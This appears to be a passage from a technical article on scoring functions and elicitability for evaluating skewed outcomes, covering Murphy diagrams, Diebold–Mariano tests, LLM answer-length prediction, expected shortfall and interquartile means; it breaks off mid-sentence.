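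The evidence is mixed on whether a standard error measure can serve as a rough guide to usefulness. Economists have reported that forecasts with low error do not reliably earn high profits, a finding Gneiting blamed on poorly matched evaluation methods in a 2012 talk. One of his students had repeated a 1993 study of this question with better matched methods and found correlations between 0.37 and 0.75 across three error measures and four rules for turning forecasts into trades. The relationship is clear, but at the lower end it is too weak for a standard measure to replace the actual payoff when the payoff is known.

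The second remedy is for evaluators who can't quantify the consequences of errors but know which property of the distribution they need. Fissler and colleagues choose that property first, based on the user's goal, and then choose the scoring function. An insurer setting prices needs the mean because premiums have to cover total claims. Similarly, someone budgeting for 1,000 runs of an AI model needs the mean number of tokens per run because the budget has to cover the total. Some properties, including expected shortfall, have no strictly consistent scoring function of their own, which limits this remedy.

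The theory does not determine which functional to name. For model A, stating 1 is optimal under one consistent scoring function and stating 100 is optimal under another.

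## Ranking predictors of skewed evaluation results

Evaluators sometimes want to predict a quantity before a run, such as its length, its cost or the outcome on an unseen task. To compare two predictors, they collect each one's predictions for many cases, use a scoring function to penalize each prediction once the outcome is known, and average the penalties. If the predictors are meant to predict the mean, the scoring function should be consistent for the mean. Infinitely many scoring functions meet this condition, and Krüger and Ziegel (2018) point out in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* that the ranking may depend on which one the evaluator uses.

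Consistency gives no guarantee about the order of two predictors that both miss the true mean. Suppose that nine of ten tasks use 10 thousand tokens each and the tenth uses 1,000 thousand. Predictor P states 10 for the short tasks and 700 for the long one, while predictor Q states 20 and 900. With all quantities in thousands of tokens, the average penalties are:

| Scoring function | P | Q | Lower penalty |
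|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 9,000 | 1,090 | Q |
| Poisson deviance | 11.3 | 6.6 | Q |
| Gamma deviance | 0.014 | 0.349 | P |

All three functions are consistent for the mean. P is exactly right on nine tasks and 30% too low on the tenth. Q predicts double the correct value on those nine tasks and is 10% too low on the tenth.

### Elementary penalties and decision thresholds

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain such disagreements by splitting every scoring function that is consistent for the mean into the same simple pieces. For a threshold $\theta$, the elementary penalty is

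$$S_\theta(x,y) = \begin{cases} |y-\theta| & \text{if } \min(x,y) \le \theta < \max(x,y), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty is the loss from a wrong yes-or-no decision. For example, an investor can pay $\theta$ now for an unknown future revenue $y$, and she invests if the predicted mean $x$ is above $\theta$. Her penalty is what she loses, or fails to earn, compared with someone who knew $y$ in advance.

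Token costs have the same structure. Suppose a team can pay for a run by the token or at a flat price of $\theta$, and chooses the flat price whenever the predicted mean cost is above $\theta$. The team overpays by $|y - \theta|$ if the prediction and the actual by-the-token cost $y$ fall on opposite sides of $\theta$, and otherwise it has chosen correctly.

Every Bregman function is a weighted sum of these penalties, and for a smooth $\phi$ the weights are its second derivative:

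$$S(x,y) = \int S_\theta(x,y)\,\phi''(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

When $x$ is above $y$, the right-hand side is $\int_y^x (\theta - y)\phi''(\theta)\,d\theta$. Integrating by parts gives $\phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$, which is the Bregman form. The case where $x$ is below $y$ works the same way.

Choosing a scoring function for the mean therefore amounts to deciding how much each threshold matters. Squared error gives every threshold a weight of 2, the Poisson deviance gives it $2/\theta$, and the gamma deviance gives it $2/\theta^2$. At four thresholds, P and Q compare as follows:

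| Threshold $\theta$ | Average overpayment, P | Average overpayment, Q | Weight in squared error | Weight in Poisson deviance | Weight in gamma deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.0089 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 800 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.000003 |
| 950 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.0021 | 0.000002 |

P leads to better decisions when the flat price is between 10 and 20, and Q does when it is between 700 and 900. The gamma deviance weights a threshold of 15 nearly 3,000 times as heavily as a threshold of 800, so P has the lower gamma deviance.

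Quantiles have a similar decomposition. Their elementary penalty is $1-\alpha$ if $y \le \theta < x$ and $\alpha$ if $x \le \theta < y$, however far the outcome is from $\theta$. It corresponds to a bet with fixed stakes on whether the outcome will exceed $\theta$. The pinball loss weights all thresholds $\theta$ equally.

### Reading a Murphy diagram

Ehm and colleagues propose plotting each predictor's average elementary penalty against $\theta$ in a Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who used similar plots in the 1970s. Lower curves are better. In the token example, P's curve stays at 0 up to a threshold of 700, jumps to 30 and falls steadily to 0 at 1,000. Q's curve rises from 0 to 9 between 10 and 20, drops back to 0 and stays there until 900, where it joins P's curve. The area under each curve, 4,500 for P and 545 for Q, is half the predictor's mean squared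 error.

If the curves cross, as they do here, each predictor is better for some decisions, and an evaluator can reverse the ranking by changing the weights. If one curve is never above the other, that predictor dominates, meaning its average penalty is at least as low as the other's under every scoring function consistent for the mean. To check this on a finite set of cases, an evaluator only needs to compare the curves at each stated number and just below it. A predictor that dominates on the observed cases may not dominate on new ones.

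Either of two conditions guarantees that one predictor dominates another in expectation. Ehm and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Holzmann and Eulert for two predictors that each make ideal use of their information. If one has all of the other's information and more, it dominates. A predictor also dominates if its number always lies between the other's number and the true mean given their combined information. Real predictors rarely meet either condition exactly.

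The data in the same paper show both patterns. Over 129 quarters of US inflation, a survey of professional forecasters had lower penalties than a survey of consumers at low thresholds, but higher penalties at high thresholds. The consumers' advantage may come from a run of high inflation before 1992. In predicting recessions over 186 quarters, the professionals had lower penalties than a statistical model at every threshold. In an artificial data set of ten forecasters and 21 events, one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs, so an evaluator comparing many predictors should probably not expect one to have the lowest penalties at every threshold.

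### How a few long runs decide a comparison

Multiplying a prediction and its outcome by 100 multiplies the squared error by 10,000 and the Poisson deviance by 100, but leaves the gamma deviance unchanged. In the token example, Q's squared error is 80,000 lower than P's on the one long run, while P's total is only 900 lower than Q's across the nine short runs, so ranking them by squared error in effect compares them on a single task.

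The gamma deviance removes this effect of size, but it does not protect the comparison against a run that nobody expected to be long. For any Bregman function, the difference in penalty between stating $x_1$ and stating $x_2$ on one case is

$$S(x_1,y) - S(x_2,y) = c - (\phi'(x_1) - \phi'(x_2))\,y,$$

where $c$ depends only on the two stated numbers. The difference is linear in the outcome, so a sufficiently extreme outcome can outweigh everything else. The gamma deviance is most sensitive where the stated numbers are small. Suppose one of the nine short tasks goes into a loop and uses 1,000 thousand tokens. P's average gamma deviance rises to 18.9 and Q's to 9.3, so Q is now ahead, only because it stated 20 for that task and P stated 10. Whether this reversal is right depends on how often such loops happen, and one case is poor evidence of that.

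The gamma deviance suits data in which some tasks are predictably long. Absolute error limits one case's effect on the comparison between two predictors to $|x_1 - x_2|$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their predictions for that case, but it ranks them as predictors of the median.

If the actual consequences of errors are unknown, the range of possible outcomes still rules out some scoring functions. The gamma deviance requires outcomes above zero, so it can't be used on harm scales that start at 0, while the Poisson deviance allows zeros. The choice among the remaining functions depends on which thresholds matter. Fissler and colleagues used the gamma deviance on the workers' compensation claims, partly because the costs were right-skewed. On held-out claims, the uncorrected regression on log costs had an average gamma deviance of 11.8, worse than the 5.04 from predicting the same number for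 every claim. With a correction factor, the regression averaged 3.83.

Giving more weight to high thresholds penalizes overestimates more than equally large underestimates, which might be the opposite of what someone concerned about very long runs wants. The documentation of scores, a Python package for evaluating forecasts, compares two synthetic rainfall predictors, one biased low by roughly 10% and the other biased high by about as much. Their mean squared errors are almost equal, at 5.40 and 5.38. With weights that grow as $e^{\theta/10}$, their average penalties are 67.8 and 114.5, so the low predictor does clearly better. This happens because the penalty is largest at thresholds close to the prediction, which is at the top of the gap between prediction and outcome for an overestimate and at the bottom for an underestimate.

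### Testing a difference in average penalty

The usual test for whether one predictor is really better is the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists introduced in 1995. For each case $i$, the evaluator takes the difference between the two penalties, $d_i = S(x_{i1}, y_i) - S(x_{i2}, y_i)$, and computes

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of cases. With independent cases this is an ordinary t-test, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant in large samples. Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent evidence about new prompts, so the evaluator should first average the differences within each prompt.

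For P minus Q in the original token example, $t$ is 0.99 under squared error and −6.4 under the gamma deviance. Ten cases are too few for the test to be reliable, but the 0.99 reflects a general pattern. If one case has a difference of $D$ and all the others have a difference of zero, $t$ is exactly 1 regardless of $D$ or the number of cases, so a single extreme run can put a predictor ahead but can't make the lead significant.

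The test has more power when the score differences vary little relative to their average. Fissler and colleagues simulated gamma-distributed outcomes and compared a correctly specified model with one that always predicts the same number. As the test set grew, the difference in gamma deviance stabilized fastest, with the Poisson deviance among the runners-up, while outliers disturbed the squared-error comparison. This fits a theoretical argument that a scoring function derived from the outcome's true distribution gives a powerful test. However, Fissler and colleagues warn that slight changes to the simulated data change the results a lot. If the outcomes have infinite variance, the score differences can too, and in that case the normal approximation behind the test fails.

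Ehm and colleagues apply the test at each threshold of a Murphy diagram and draw a 95% confidence band around the difference between the curves. For inflation, the band includes zero at every threshold, so the crossing described above could be due to chance. For recessions, it excludes zero only at low thresholds, although the professionals' curve is lower everywhere. The 95% level applies to each threshold separately, so with many thresholds the band will exclude zero at some of them by chance. The same problem arises if an evaluator tries several scoring functions and reports the one with a significant result. Ehm and colleagues quote the economist Andrew Patton, who recommends naming a single scoring function in advance. They agree when forecasters are paid, but think Murphy diagrams are needed when many users with different costs rely on the same forecasts.

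### Predicting the length of an answer

Companies that serve language models predict how long each answer will be so that they can schedule requests and reserve memory. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Robust Length Prediction*, using two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Earlier predictors were trained on one sampled answer per prompt, as if every answer to a prompt would have the same length. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 16 answers to each prompt, using prompts that covered mathematics, coding, long documents and chat.

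They also ran selected prompts 100 times. In the six examples they highlight, the longest answer was 1.98 to 4.03 times the median. This is weak evidence for a heavy tail, although they describe it as consistent with one. The longest of 100 draws from an exponential distribution, which does not have a heavy tail, averages about 7.5 times the median.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*. They sampled 100 answers to each of 1,000 chat prompts. The 90th percentile of answer length was on average 4.62 times the median, and the 99th percentile 10.77 times, compared with 3.3 and 6.6 for an exponential distribution. Part of the contrast may come from the setup, since Wang and colleagues used a fixed system prompt (standing instructions to the model), which often made lengths less variable in their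 test on coding tasks. Workloads also differ, and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) shows light-tailed answer lengths in one set of requests and a heavier tail in another.

The median minimizes average absolute error, so Wang and colleagues made each prompt's median length their target. They trained one predictor, ProD-M, on the median of the 16 lengths and another, ProD-D, on a histogram of all 16. The table gives the average absolute error in tokens, measured against the median length of 16 answers to each test prompt. TRAIL-last is the earlier method with the lowest average error, and "constant" predicts the training set's median length for every prompt. The noise radius is the average distance between a single answer's length and its prompt's median length.

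| Setting | Constant | TRAIL-last | ProD-M | ProD-D | Noise radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 59.59 | 35.13 | 30.80 | 30.35 | 32.94 |
| Qwen, coding | 56.41 | 36.63 | 32.08 | 31.76 | 25.18 |
| Qwen, long documents | 146.11 | 57.68 | 55.54 | 51.41 | 57.18 |
| Qwen, chat | 264.90 | 127.47 | 124.53 | 113.60 | 56.05 |
| Qwen, average | 131.75 | 64.23 | 60.74 | 56.78 | 42.84 |
| Llama, mathematics | 32.07 | 24.51 | 20.32 | 19.57 | 20.39 |
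| Llama, coding | 37.83 | 35.74 | 29.96 | 26.61 | 27.07 |
| Llama, long documents | 95.69 | 41.04 | 38.13 | 37.68 | 56.38 |
| Llama, chat | 213.31 | 95.03 | 94.59 | 93.39 | 45.71 |
| Llama, average | 94.73 | 49.08 | 45.75 | 44.31 | 37.38 |

ProD-D has the lowest error in all eight settings, and its average error is 11.6% lower than TRAIL-last's on Qwen and 9.7% lower on Llama. Nearly half of the improvement on Qwen comes from chat, where errors are largest, so one setting strongly influences the average even with absolute error.

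ProD-D's error is below the noise radius in five settings. That would be impossible on average if the task were to predict single answers, but ProD-D is tested against the median of 16 answers, which varies much less. When Wang and colleagues trained ProD-M on one answer per prompt and tested it on single answers, its average error on Qwen rose from 60.74 to 80.93. With the same training, its average error against the median of 16 answers was about 66, so most of the rise came from noisier test labels rather than worse predictions.

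### Reserving memory or budgeting a total

A good prediction of the median can be a poor basis for reserving memory. While a model writes an answer, it stores data for every token in a KV cache. *Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty* (Cheng, Do and Nguyen, 2026) reports that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 2.5 MB per token, or 5 GB for an answer of 2,000 tokens. In the paper's setting, the operator must reserve this memory before knowing the answer's length. If the reservation is too small, the system stops the request and restarts it from scratch, while an overly large one leaves memory idle that other requests could have used.

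If we ignore the limit on total memory, the ratio of the two penalties again determines which quantile to reserve. If each missing token carries a penalty of $c_p$ and each unused one a penalty of $c_w$, the quantile's level is $c_p/(c_p + c_w)$. When the penalty for a missing token is 99 times that for an unused one, the operator needs the 99th percentile, which for Zheng and colleagues' chat prompts was on average more than ten times the median. Cheng and colleagues derive the level from the penalties and also allow for shifts in the length distribution. In tests on records of real workloads, their method incurred a penalty up to 56% lower than reserving a fixed quantile did, and no fixed quantile was best for all penalty ratios.

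A budget for total resource use still requires the mean. Cheng and colleagues use the mean length themselves when they calculate how long the system takes to serve requests, since variation averages out over many requests. Similarly, the system in *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) estimates the needs of a shared memory pool from the average length of past answers, with a minimum total for times when few requests are running. A budget based on medians would be too low for right-skewed lengths like these. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the longest tenth of answers contained 35.7% of all tokens.

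The right test depends on which summary the predictors are meant to predict. To rank predictors of the mean, an evaluator can replace the 16 lengths for each prompt with their average. This doesn't change the comparison, because the difference between two predictors' penalties is linear in the outcome. For a high quantile, the evaluator has to apply the pinball loss to each of the 16 lengths separately, because averaging them first would remove the long answers that the reservation is meant to cover. The ranking can also depend on the summary. If the two rainfall predictors in the scores documentation are scored as forecasts of the 90th percentile, the one that is biased high has a much lower penalty, 0.12 against 0.77. ProD-D predicts a whole histogram, so an operator could read a mean or a 90th percentile from it, but Wang and colleagues tested only its median.

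Some uses require more than one summary. To decide which request to run next, Zheng and colleagues use the predicted mean answer length plus a multiple of the expected shortfall, which is the average length of the longest tenth of answers. Adding this second term, because one long answer can hold up the queue, reduced the average delay per token from 0.75 to 0.67 seconds. The shape of the predicted distribution mattered more, since the delay was 1.63 seconds with a log-normal distribution instead of a heavier-tailed one.

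## Summaries that no error measure can check on their own

Zheng and colleagues' scheduler relies partly on a predicted expected shortfall of answer length. To rank two predictors of that number, an evaluator would want a scoring function whose expected value is lowest only at the true expected shortfall, just as expected squared error is lowest only at the mean. No such strictly consistent function exists, so expected shortfall is not elicitable. The interquartile mean, the variance and the worst possible outcome are not elicitable either. Asking forecasters for one or two extra numbers solves the problem for expected shortfall, the interquartile mean and the variance, but not for the worst possible outcome.

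### The level set condition

A simple test, which Gneiting credits to Osband's thesis, shows that many functionals are not elicitable. If two distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$ have the same value $t$ of an elicitable functional $T$, every mixture of them must also have the value $t$. A mixture $F_p$ draws its outcome from $F_1$ with probability $p$ and from $F_0$ otherwise, as when an evaluator pools runs from two sets of prompts.

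Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives the proof in a few lines. Let $S$ be strictly consistent for $T$. The expected penalty under the mixture is a weighted average of the two separate ones:

$$E_{F_p}[S(x,Y)] = (1-p)\,E_{F_0}[S(x,Y)] + p\,E_{F_1}[S(x,Y)].$$

Stating $t$ minimizes both terms on the right, so it also minimizes the left side. Under strict consistency, the only minimizer is $T(F_p)$, so $T(F_p) = t$.

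The mean passes this test, since two groups of runs with a mean of 5 still have a mean of 5 after pooling. Quantiles pass as well. Three other functionals fail:

| Functional | First distribution | Second distribution | Value for each | Value for the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall, worst half | 2 for certain | 0 with chance 3/4, 4 with chance 1/4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 2 for certain | 0 with chance 5/8, 8 with chance 3/8 | 2 | 1.75 |
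| Variance | 0 for certain | 2 for certain | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the worst half of the second distribution has probability 1/4 at 4 and 1/4 at 0, so it averages 2. The mixture gives 0 with probability 3/8, 2 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/8. Its worst half has probability 1/8 at 4 and 3/8 at 2, so it averages 2.5. A scoring function that made 2 the best answer for both distributions would also make 2 the best answer for the mixture, where the correct answer is 2.5.

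The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of a distribution. For the second distribution, that leaves 3/8 at 0 and 1/8 at 8, which average 2. In the mixture, the 8s have a probability of only 3/16, so they all fall in the top quarter and are dropped. That leaves 1/16 at 0 and 7/16 at 2, which average 1.75. Both functionals fail because whether an outcome counts towards the average depends on the rest of the distribution.

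Ziegel extended Gneiting's result for expected shortfall to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles in which worse outcomes get at least as much weight as better ones. The ordinary mean is the only elicitable member of this family, so reweighting the tail doesn't produce a summary that an error measure can check on its own.

### The variance and the mode

An evaluator can score the variance by asking for the mean as well. The mean and the variance together determine $E[Y]$ and $E[Y^2]$, and the reverse is also true. As *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) notes, these two moments are jointly elicitable, because one can simply add a penalty for each. With a stated mean $m$ and a stated variance $v$, the sum is

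$$(m-y)^2 + (v + m^2 - y^2)^2,$$

and its expectation is lowest when $m = E[Y]$ and $v + m^2 = E[Y^2]$. The second term requires a finite fourth moment, which rules it out for many heavy-tailed outcomes.

Evaluators of AI models can also check a reported variance without a reported mean by running the same prompt twice. For two independent runs, $(y_1 - y_2)^2/2$ has an expected value equal to the variance, so expected squared error against that quantity is lowest when the reported variance is correct. This doesn't contradict the level set condition, which applies to penalties that depend on a single outcome.

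The mode, or most common value, passes the level set test, but Heinrich proved in 2014 that it is not elicitable in general. The test can therefore rule out elicitability but can't establish it. The problem arises with continuous outcomes. On a harm scale with a few possible ratings, a penalty of 1 for reporting a wrong rating has the expected value $1 - P(Y = x)$, where $x$ is the reported rating. This value is lowest for the most common rating, so the penalty elicits the mode as long as the evaluator accepts either answer when two ratings tie.

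### Scoring expected shortfall together with a quantile

The repair for the variance depends on rewriting the two numbers as two elicitable ones. Researchers had conjectured that no other kind of repair was possible. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, disproved this by showing that expected shortfall is jointly elicitable with the quantile at which the worst share begins. In the example above, the two distributions have the same expected shortfall but different medians, 2 and 0, so the level set condition for the pair does not restrict their mixture.

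To see how a joint loss works, let $v$ be the stated quantile, $e$ the stated expected shortfall and $\beta$ the worst share, and define

$$L(v,y) = v + \frac{\max(y-v,\,0)}{\beta}.$$

This is the pinball loss at level $1-\beta$, divided by $\beta$, plus the outcome itself. Its expected value is therefore smallest at $v = q_{1-\beta}$, where it equals $\mathrm{ES}_\beta$. For model A and the worst tenth, the quantile is 1, so $L$ is 1 on the 95 good runs and $1 + 99/0.1 = 991$ on the five bad ones. The average is 50.5, which is the correct expected shortfall.

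Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, write Fissler and Ziegel's class of losses for the case where high outcomes are bad. For positive $e$, one simple member is, up to a constant factor,

$$S(v,e,y) = \log e + \frac{L(v,y)}{e} - 1.$$

Whatever $e$ is, the expected penalty is lowest when $v$ is the true quantile. At that quantile it becomes $\log e + \mathrm{ES}_\beta/e - 1$, which has the slope $(e - \mathrm{ES}_\beta)/e^2$. The penalty falls until $e$ reaches the true expected shortfall and rises afterwards. For model A, five possible answers have these average penalties:

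| Stated quantile | Stated expected shortfall | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.11 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 5.95 | 9.27 |

The correct pair ranks first. But the forecaster in the second row, who reports nearly twice the true expected shortfall, does better than the one in the fourth row, who gets the expected shortfall exactly right but misses the quantile. A lower joint penalty means a better pair, but it doesn't show which forecaster had the better expected shortfall.

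The comparison is simpler if everyone uses the same quantile $v$. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) calls expected shortfall "conditionally elicitable" because it is an ordinary mean once $v$ is fixed. An evaluator can then use the squared error between $e$ and $L(v,y)$. If the fixed $v$ is wrong, though, the number that minimizes the expected squared error is above the true expected shortfall, because $L$ has its lowest expected value only at the true quantile.

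More generally, Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, and other researchers found that the lowest expected value of a scoring function is always jointly elicitable with the number that achieves it. This result covers expected shortfall, which is the lowest expected value of $L$, and the variance, which is the lowest expected squared error.

Someone who insists on a single number that responds to severe outcomes could use an expectile instead. The expectile at level $\tau$ minimizes a squared error that gives weight $\tau$ to undershooting and $1-\tau$ to overshooting. The 90% expectile is 32.8 for model A and 3 for model B. Ziegel proved that expectiles are the only elicitable measures that are also coherent. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of two positions together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. But expectiles are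 hard to explain. Model A's 32.8 is the point at which the average distance to outcomes below it, counting outcomes above it as zero, is nine times the corresponding average for outcomes above it.

### Scoring the interquartile mean together with the quartiles

The interquartile mean is not elicitable alone or with just one of the 25th and 75th percentiles, but it is elicitable with both. Fissler and Ziegel (2019), in *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts*, show this more generally for averages of the quantiles between two cut-off levels, which include trimmed means.

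The reason for needing both is that the interquartile mean is a difference between two optimized quantities. With a stated lower quartile $l$ and upper quartile $u$, let

$$M(l,u,y) = 2\big[0.75u - \max(u-y,0)\big] - 2\big[0.25l - \max(l-y,0)\big].$$

At the true quartiles, the expected value of $M$ is the interquartile mean. An error in $u$ lowers it, while an error in $l$ raises it. A forecaster could therefore move $M$ in a favourable direction by misstating a quartile, which was impossible with $L$. The loss has to penalize quartile errors heavily enough to remove this incentive.

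For ratings and forecasts between 0 and 10, one loss from their class is

$$41\big[S_{0.25}(l,y) + S_{0.75}(u,y)\big] + m^2 - 2m\,M(l,u,y),$$

where $m$ is the stated interquartile mean and $S_{0.25}$ and $S_{0.75}$ are pinball losses. The factor has to exceed 40, four times the largest possible $m$, to outweigh the gain from a misstated lower quartile.

This repair has practical drawbacks. A distribution that gives 0 with probability 5/8 and 8 with probability 3/8 has an interquartile mean of 2. Stating 3 instead of 2 raises the expected penalty by 1, but stating a lower quartile of 1 instead of 0 raises it by 12.4, so a contest scored with this loss would largely reward predicting quartiles. Fissler and Ziegel also show that essentially no loss for the triplet keeps its rankings under every change of units or every shift of the scale.

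The triplet is better than expected shortfall and its quantile in one respect. All three of its numbers are finite for every distribution, whereas expected shortfall is infinite for a Pareto distribution with $\alpha \le 1$.

### Worst cases and tail indices

No such repair exists for the worst possible outcome. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, study summaries whose value for any mixture of two distributions is the larger of their separate values. The worst possible outcome is such a summary, because adding even a tiny share of runs that can reach 100 gives the mixture a worst case of at least 100. Measures of how heavy a tail is behave the same way. Mixing a one-in-a-million share of a Pareto distribution with tail parameter 1.1 into one with parameter 3 raises the mean by only about 0.00001, but the mixture takes on the heavier tail,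 with parameter 1.1.

These functionals pass the level set test, so Brehmer and Strokorb use a different argument. Suppose $T(F_0) = x_0$ and $T(F_1) = x_1$ differ, and every mixture $F_\lambda$, with share $\lambda$ from $F_1$, has one of these two values. If $S$ were strictly consistent, the difference

$$D(\lambda) = E_{F_\lambda}[S(x_0,Y)] - E_{F_\lambda}[S(x_1,Y)]$$

would be negative at $\lambda = 0$ and positive at $\lambda = 1$. It is a straight line in $\lambda$, so it crosses zero somewhere in between. At that point $x_0$ and $x_1$ have equal expected penalties, but one of them is the true value and should have a strictly lower penalty than the other. This contradiction shows that $S$ can't exist.

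Harsher penalties don't avoid the problem. Suppose stating 1 instead of 100 adds a million to the penalty when the outcome is 100, while stating 100 instead of 1 adds one when the outcome is 1. Stating 1 is still the better choice whenever the chance of a 100 is below about one in a million, even though the worst case is 100. Repeating the run a fixed number of times doesn't help either, because if the chance of a 100 is small enough, the runs will nearly always all give 1.

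An evaluator can penalize a claimed upper bound when an outcome exceeds it. But every bound at or above the true worst case then gets the same score, so a forecaster can always avoid the penalty by stating an enormous number.

Brehmer and Strokorb then prove that, in a wide range of settings, auxiliary numbers don't help. Their proof covers lists of elicitable numbers that change continuously as one distribution's share in a mixture grows, as means and quantiles do under weak conditions. Any formula that recovered the worst case from such a list would have to give a constant value $C$ over some small range of the list's values. Mixing in a tiny share of a distribution whose worst case is above $C$ keeps the list inside that range but raises the mixture's worst case above $C$. The formula would still give $C$, so no such formula can exist if there is always a more severe distribution.

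A coarse harm scale is an exception because its highest rating can occur and no distribution can have a worst case above it. On a scale from 1 to 10, a forecaster can state the probability of each rating, and the worst case is the highest rating with a probability above zero. It is still hard to tell a probability of zero from a very small one.

Scoring whole distributions doesn't remove this difficulty. A proper scoring rule penalizes a forecast distribution and gives the true distribution the lowest expected penalty. Let $G$ be the truth, and let a forecaster state $F_\lambda = \lambda F + (1-\lambda)G$, where $F$ has a much worse tail. Brehmer and Strokorb show that this forecast's expected penalty exceeds the minimum by at most

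$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,c,$$

where $c$ is the excess penalty for forecasting $G$ when $F$ is true. If $c$ is finite, the bound goes to zero with $\lambda$, although the forecast's worst case remains as bad as that of $F$.

The continuous ranked probability score, which integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the outcome is always 1. A forecast that gives 1 a probability of 0.999 and 100 a probability of 0.001 gets a score of $99 \times 0.001^2$, or about 0.0001. A forecast of exactly 1.01 gets 0.01, a hundred times as large a penalty, although its worst case is off by only 0.01 and the first forecast's is off by 99. Earlier work had found this weakness in versions of the score that give more weight to the tail, and Brehmer and Strokorb extended the finding to all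 proper scoring rules with finite expected penalties.

They add that users often want a tail index only as a step towards a high quantile or an expected shortfall, both of which are easier to score. An evaluator concerned about bad luck over 100 independent runs could ask for the median of the highest outcome among them. This equals the $0.5^{1/100}$ quantile, or about the 99.3% quantile, of a single run's outcome, so the evaluator can check it with the pinball loss.

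### The dispute over expected shortfall

The debate began in finance, where regulators were considering replacing value at risk, which is a quantile, with expected shortfall. In 2013 Ziegel thought it was unclear how to compare forecasts of a measure that is not elicitable. Tests of expected shortfall forecasts existed, but they didn't rank competing methods. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) similarly argued that no function could define the forecasting error for expected shortfall, so people couldn't test it against a benchmark model as they did quantiles.

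Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 that elicitability is irrelevant to testing whether a single model is correct. According to *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016), they later proposed a separate concept, "backtestability", which expected shortfall satisfies. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) concludes that the argument against expected shortfall has "fallen by the wayside" because expected shortfall and its quantile are jointly elicitable.

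Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, accept that testing one model does not require elicitability but maintain that comparing several does. This distinction seems right. An evaluator can test one forecast pair without a strictly consistent scoring function, by checking whether a share $\beta$ of new outcomes exceeds $v$ and whether the average of $L(v,y)$ is close to $e$.

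However, passing such a test is weak evidence of quality. In their simulation, each day's return had a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changed daily. One method knew the daily mean, while the other used the same long-run distribution every day. With 250 days of data, tests of correctness tended to accept the second method, even though the first was better informed. A predictor of answer length could also pass by giving the benchmark's overall quantile and expected shortfall for every prompt, but these identical predictions would be useless for deciding which request to run first.

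Applying the Diebold–Mariano test to the joint-loss penalties can detect the difference. The evaluator also has to decide which method bears the burden of proof. Accepting a new method unless it is significantly worse than the standard one favours the new method when data are scarce. Requiring it to be significantly better favours the standard method. Fissler and colleagues compare this stricter rule to trials that must show a new medicine is superior.

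### Benchmark reports and forecasting contests

A benchmark report usually involves no forecast. An evaluator who runs a model 1,000 times can average the worst 100 outcomes and report the result without a scoring function to check it. The evaluator can also compare two models' expected shortfalls, since these are properties of two sets of outcomes. Non-elicitability is therefore no reason to avoid reporting the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend. Its sampling error matters more.

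The failed level set condition matters when a report combines categories. Two equally large sets of prompts can each have an expected shortfall of 2 but an expected shortfall of 2.5 when pooled. The pooled expected shortfall is never below the average of the separate values, weighted by the number of runs, so averaging category results can understate the tail. The pooled interquartile mean can be above or below that kind of average. For both summaries, the evaluator needs the underlying outcomes to calculate the pooled value.

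Claims about worst cases require more care even without a contest. Anyone with the data can check the highest harm rating in 1,000 runs, but a statement that the model can never do worse is a prediction. One worse run would refute it, while even a long series of milder runs can't rule out a sufficiently rare disaster.

Because no error measure can check these summaries on their own, a forecasting contest should ask contestants who predict the expected shortfall to state the quantile too, and those who predict the interquartile mean to state both quartiles. A predictor trained on single outcomes should also predict these extra values, because training minimizes an average penalty too.

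Scoring forecasts by squared error against the expected shortfall of several runs of each prompt avoids the extra numbers, but it favors forecasts of the average result from such small samples, which can be well below the true value. With ten runs of model A, the worst tenth is the single highest outcome. Its expected value is $0.95^{10} \times 1 + (1 - 0.95^{10}) \times 100 = 40.7$, so a forecaster who states the correct 50.5 would score worse on average than one who states 40.7.

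## Estimating each summary from few heavy-tailed runs

With few runs, estimates of the mean and other summaries can be inaccurate, not only estimates of the expected shortfall. The true value of a functional is the value that unlimited runs would give, and an estimator is the calculation an evaluator uses to approximate it from the runs available. If the sample mean is too noisy, the evaluator can look for a better estimator of the mean or report the median instead, but the median describes a different property of the distribution.

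### A log-normal example

Suppose outcomes are log-normal with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2, as in the earlier token example measured in thousands of tokens. The mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2} = 7.39$ and the 95th percentile is $e^{1.645\sigma} = 26.8$.

The standard error of the sample mean, as a share of the true mean, is

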